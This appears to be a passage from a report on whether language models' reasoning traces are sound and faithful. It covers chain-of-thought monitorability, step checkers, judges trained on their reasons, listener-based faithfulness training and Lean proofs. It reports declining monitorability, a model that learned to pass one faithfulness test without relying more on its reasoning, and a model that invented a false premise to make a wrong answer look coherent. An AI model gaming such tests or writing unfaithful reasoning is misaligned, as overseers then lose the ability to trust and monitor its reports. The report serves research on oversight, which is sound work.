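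UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. OpenAI's researchers seem to agree about the direction. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The system card says that a few more declines like Astra's would make OpenAI much less confident that it could catch many kinds of misbehaviour.

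### Whether flawed training traces are responsible

Nobody has connected the low faithfulness scores of deployed models to flawed reasoning traces in their training data. Young found that a model's family and training method predict its score better than its size does. But the 12 models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the quality of the traces they learned from.

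Li and colleagues compared three Qwen models with versions of them distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Agreement between internal commitment and the written answer hardly changed at 7 billion parameters, rose by 5.6 points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 points at 32 billion, where a single test accounted for most of the drop. If imitating a reasoning model's traces reliably made models less faithful, agreement should have fallen at every size. In the largest model, the kind of mismatch changed more than the amount. Idle continuation fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, while direct conflict between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Flawed traces in the distillation data could have contributed to this shift, but so could other parts of the training.

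Pachocki and colleagues report that training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. No other recent finding comes closer to implicating imitation, but this one concerns who wrote the training text, not whether its reasoning steps were correct. Only the experiment with misprinted sums has shown that wrong steps themselves cause unfaithful reasoning, and it used models far smaller than any that people use.

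## Which checks work when an argument reads well

No single check covers soundness, faithfulness and a judge's resistance to persuasion, so developers need to know which of these each check tests.

### Checking the steps

Answer filtering ignores the steps, so the obvious remedy is to check them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, uses "outcome reward" for a score given to the final answer and "process reward" for the sum of scores given to the steps. A model that scores the steps is a process reward model, or step checker. Developers can use one to discard bad traces before fine-tuning or to score attempts during reinforcement learning.

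Labels from human experts test soundness most directly, but they take a long time to produce. Gonzalez and colleagues' graders spent about 45 minutes on each proof, and at that pace 10,000 proofs would take 7,500 hours.

Many developers therefore estimate the value of a step automatically. They have a model continue from that point several times and count how many continuations reach the right answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which uses this idea to filter distillation, scores each part of a trace by how much it changes the chance of success:

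$$r_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$$

Here V_t is the share of continuations that succeed after part t. A trace with 20 steps and 8 continuations from each step requires 160 extra partial solutions, while answer filtering requires one comparison. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the labels still depend on the final answer. They therefore miss the same kind of error that the answer key misses.

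Suppose, using invented percentages, that a weak model gives the correct answer of 15 in 60% of its attempts at the problem where the cyclist rides for an hour at each speed. Once the trace includes the false rule that the average speed is the mean of the speeds, nearly every continuation reaches 15, so the rule earns about +0.4. The true statement that the cyclist covers 30 km might earn only +0.2, because some continuations stop there and answer 30. The false rule would lose points on a ride with unequal times, so this method can catch it, but only if the training problems include such rides and someone compares the rule's scores across them.

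*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses no answer keys. It places markers of correctness between the steps of a trace, measures the probability a language model gives each marker, and trains a step checker on those judgements. The method needs little human labour, but the language model learned its probabilities from text. If people usually write a false rule as though it were true, the model is likely to mark it as correct, and the step checker will learn to do the same. The method compares several traces at once, which makes the judgements more reliable, but this would not help much if all the traces used the same false rule.

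According to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026), the ProcessBench study also found that several step checkers generalised poorly to harder problems. Developers need the checkers most on these problems, because that is where traces that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are most common.

A program can replace the step checker if the model writes its claims in a fixed format. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) fine-tunes a model on synthetic traces that put each claim in a predictable place, then uses reinforcement learning to reward claims that a program finds correct. In chess, for example, a program can check the model's claims about where the pieces stand, however confidently they are worded. The method needs a new format for each subject, and it works only where a program can establish the facts.

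Rewarding reasoning steps does not always work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested rewards based on model judges, rules that matched intermediate values, and the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. A reward that seemed reasonable for linear algebra was also very different from one that suited logical inference.

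### Asking follow-up questions

Lee and colleagues test a rationale by using it to answer more questions. For a multiple-choice problem, they give the rationale back to the model and ask separately whether each option is correct. They keep the rationale for fine-tuning if it led to the right answer and to at least F − t right verdicts, where F is the number of options and t is the number of mistakes allowed.

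This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points over answer filtering in six comparisons (two models on three tests). The strictest setting used only 42% of the rationales on a commonsense test and 74% on a science test, but still did better than keeping every rationale with a right answer. GPT-4o also rated the trained model's reasoning as slightly more robust on 100 logic questions, though a model judge's rating is weak evidence of soundness.

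The gains from filtering rationales are small, and accuracy alone would not justify the effort. On the logic test, a Llama model fine-tuned on answers without rationales scored 77.4%, while the best version trained on its own rationales scored 69.5%. The reason to filter is to improve the model's reasoning, which only the GPT-4o ratings measured directly.

If the options for the original ride are 10, 15, 20 and 30 km/h, the mean-of-speeds rule gives the right verdict on all four, so questions about those options would not expose it. A question about a changed ride, with 20 km at each speed, would expose the rule. Lee and colleagues did not test follow-ups of that kind, and their method so far covers only multiple-choice questions.

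### Training judges on their reasons

Many model judges write out their reasons before giving a verdict. If training rewards only the verdict, the judge can learn to give bad reasons for correct verdicts. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes this danger in training a model to grade proofs. It used a second model to check the grader's reasoning for surface anomalies, which flagged 0.6% to 2.0% of outputs. Training then remained stable, but such a filter removes reasoning that reads badly, so a fluent critique with a bad argument would pass.

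Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed fluent arguments in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used pairs of responses for which people had recorded a preference and their reasons for it, and had GPT-5 split those reasons into separate points. The judge model listed its own reasons before choosing a response. Another model then matched the judge's reasons to the human ones, allowing each reason only one match.

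In one example, a user wants adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. One of the two responses never names the game and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 noticed both faults and chose the other response. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice, but it praised that response's emoji and the heading that labelled the adverts as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

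The researchers trained some Qwen judges on verdicts alone and others on the product of two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{verdict}}$$

The verdict score is 1 or 0. The reasons score is higher when the judge lists reasons that match the human ones, especially if it lists them near the top. A right verdict with no matching reasons gets a total score of 0.

| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
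|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, general tasks | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 24% | 17% | 25% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing the two | 18% | 62% | under 0.1% |

Judges trained only on verdicts drifted towards generic reasons, such as that one response was "more detailed". When training also supervised the reasons, 98.7% of them cited specific evidence, and the verdicts improved too. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult judgements, the larger judge scored 75.7% after training on verdicts alone and 82.0% after training on both. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

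The 98.7% figure needs careful reading. It shows that the judge pointed to something specific, not that it had understood what it pointed to. Its reasons matched only 37% of the human ones, and on creative writing it did barely better than before training. (The human lists may omit good reasons, so a low match does not prove that the rest were bad.)

It is also unclear how well such a judge would resist a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. The nearest evidence comes from RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a judge. The smaller judge scored 83.6% on it after training on verdicts alone and 86.7% after training on both. Nobody gave these judges Cai and colleagues' test, which varies only the explanation. The training method also requires people to write down their reasons, which makes it hard to scale.

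### Training for faithfulness

A developer can also train the model itself to write more faithful traces. REMUL, a method from Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, assumes that a trace is more faithful if other models can carry out its reasoning. A "speaker" model writes a trace and an answer. The researchers cut the trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and give each piece to three "listener" models, which continue it to an answer of their own. The speaker's reward is the number of times a listener reaches the speaker's answer:

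$$r_{\text{match}} = \sum_{i=1}^{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathbf{1}[a_{ij} = a]$$

Here, a is the speaker's answer and a_ij is listener i's answer after cut j, so the highest reward is 9. In a separate stage, the researchers fine-tune the speaker on correct answers and leave the trace out of the loss.

Researchers trained two models on 1,250 questions. The table gives averages across four reasoning tests for Qwen3-14B, calculated from the published scores. The last column shows how much accuracy falls when researchers insert mistakes into the trace, on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score suggests that the model relies more on the trace.

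| Training | Accuracy | Mentions a hint that changed its answer | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.70 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.74 |
| Right-answer reward only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.68 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.70 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.67 |
| REMUL (listener reward, then fine-tuning on answers) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.73 |

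The listener reward alone made the model more faithful on both measures but lowered its accuracy by about three points. Fine-tuning on answers more than made up for that drop and kept most of the gain in faithfulness. Adding the two rewards failed, apparently because they interfered with each other. The improvements are modest, and three of the four tests have only 120 to 250 questions, so some of the differences may be noise.

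The model rewarded for mentioning hints mentioned them far more often than any other model, but it became the least sensitive to mistakes in its own reasoning trace. It had learned to pass one test of faithfulness without relying more on its reasoning, so a developer who used only that test would have chosen the wrong model.

REMUL's reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose the cyclist covers 20 km at each speed and the speaker's trace begins with the mean-of-speeds rule. Every listener that follows the rule will answer 15, and the speaker will earn all 9 points even though the right answer is about 13.3. The later fine-tuning discourages wrong answers in general, but it doesn't correct the trace.

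Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, add a faithfulness term to ordinary fine-tuning. A capable model first works out which earlier steps each step needs. The line "30 ÷ 2 = 15", for instance, needs the total distance and the total time. The student then learns to predict each step in two ways, and training maximises the sum over all steps of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log p_\theta(\text{step} \mid \text{all earlier steps}) \;+\; \alpha\,\log p_\theta(\text{step} \mid \text{the steps it needs})$$

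Both terms also include the question. Setting α = 0 gives standard fine-tuning. A larger α more strongly encourages the student to rely on the steps that support the next one rather than on other parts of the trace.

Liu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by estimating what share of the model's reliance on earlier steps is on steps it shouldn't need. They tested the method on Qwen3-4B, which was trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. "Combined" training also removes steps that don't lead to the answer.

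| Training | MATH: unfaithful share | MATH: accuracy | Omni-MATH-2: unfaithful share | Omni-MATH-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 75.7% | 22.1% | 34.3% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 19.8% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 35.9% |
| With the faithfulness term | 19.7% | 78.5% | 21.8% | 35.9% |
| Combined | 18.3% | 78.8% | 20.9% | 35.9% |

The faithfulness term did not reduce accuracy, but it barely improved faithfulness. On MATH, it lowered the unfaithful share by about 0.1 points, less than the standard error of about 0.6 on each figure. The combined method did better but still left the model less faithful on MATH than before any fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues describe the gains from the faithfulness term as relatively modest. They also found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers, so even a much stronger version might not make a model's answers more accurate.

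Training for faithfulness can make a bad argument more coherent. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to prefer their own most faithful reasoning traces over their least faithful ones. One question was about what would stop a car quickest, and the options included wet brake pads and worn ones. Before training, a Qwen model wrote that *dry* pads would be best, which wasn't an option, and then chose the wet ones. After training, it wrote that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and chose them again. Its score on one faithfulness test rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The steps now supported the answer, but only because the model had added a false premise, and a reader would probably find the second argument harder to dismiss.

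Accuracy rose on one of the two tests and stayed about the same on the other, so this case isn't typical, but it shows why a developer should measure soundness separately. Sun and colleagues also found that training for one test based on editing the trace improved the score on another such test in only two thirds of cases. Gains carried over more reliably from training for a test that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step and checks whether its answer changes. That test took about 20 minutes per question, while the quickest editing tests took about 0.04 seconds.

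An outsider can test a commercial model without access to its internals by deleting the steps of a reasoning trace one at a time and checking whether the answer changes. According to Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, this costs $1 to $2 per model for each task. On 486 medical questions, deleting a step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative, but Angdembay and colleagues' results suggest caution, since a model that has really solved a problem can often fill in a missing step.

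### Formal proof

Unlike the earlier checks, apart from the chess kind, a proof assistant such as Lean doesn't depend at any point on the judgement of a person or a model. The user, who may be a model, writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each inference follows from the definitions, the axioms and what the proof has already established. The result doesn't depend on how well the explanation is written or how the model found the proof, so faithfulness has no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

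To see what this does to a plausible error, write the mean-of-speeds rule as a general claim about a ride with speeds v₁ and v₂ for times t₁ and t₂. The difference between the true average and the mean of the speeds is

$$\frac{v_1t_1+v_2t_2}{t_1+t_2}-\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}=\frac{(v_1-v_2)(t_1-t_2)}{2(t_1+t_2)}$$

The right side is zero only if the speeds or the times are equal. A model could not prove the rule for all rides in Lean, but it could prove it for rides with equal times. If someone then used that theorem to answer the question about equal distances, the proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to that question.

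Famous problems need the same care. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by one of its models. The conjecture concerns the diameter of a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that the diameter is the fewest edges that are always enough to get from any corner to any other, which is 3 for a cube. Under the original Hirsch conjecture, which Francisco Santos disproved in 2010, the diameter is never more than the number of faces minus the dimension (6 − 3 for the cube). Under the polynomial version, the diameter is never more than some fixed polynomial in those two numbers, and OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists. The paper is 57 pages long, and Lean checked the proof, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves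 the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

Because Lean has checked the proof, nobody has to follow all 57 pages to know that the formal theorem is true, but somebody still has to read its statement and confirm that *every* polynomial fails for some polyhedron. If the statement were only that *one* polynomial fails, Lean would still accept a correct proof, but Santos had already shown that result. The reader also has to check the definitions of a polyhedron and its diameter. This is far less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes someone who understands the subject.

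A reader also has to check which claims the formal proof covers. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on shapes that are topologically the same as a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it in their smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the proof Lean accepted shows that one such shape exists, while the papers also state that there are infinitely many. Many results have no formal proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the company's mathematical papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results "could have issues".

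Formal proof is rarely possible outside mathematics and software. A doctor who argues that an antibiotic caused a rash relies on observations and on what usually happens, with no agreed set of axioms from which to derive the conclusion. Writing the argument in formal language would not solve this, because Lean does not check whether the premises are true. Given the premise that wet brake pads grip better than worn ones, Lean would accept the conclusion that they stop a car sooner, and someone would still have to test the brakes to find out whether they do.

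| Check | Property it tests | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels for each step | soundness | errors the labellers miss |
| Automatic step scores | soundness, indirectly | false steps that lead to right answers or that people often write |
| Follow-up questions | soundness, indirectly | false rules that work for every question asked |
| Training judges on their reasons | resistance to persuasion, so far tested mainly on style | specific reasons that are wrong |
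| Training with listeners (REMUL) | faithfulness | clear arguments for wrong answers |
| Faithfulness term in fine-tuning | faithfulness | most of the unfaithfulness, so far |
| Formal proof in Lean | soundness, given the premises; also resists persuasion | a formal statement that differs from what people meant |
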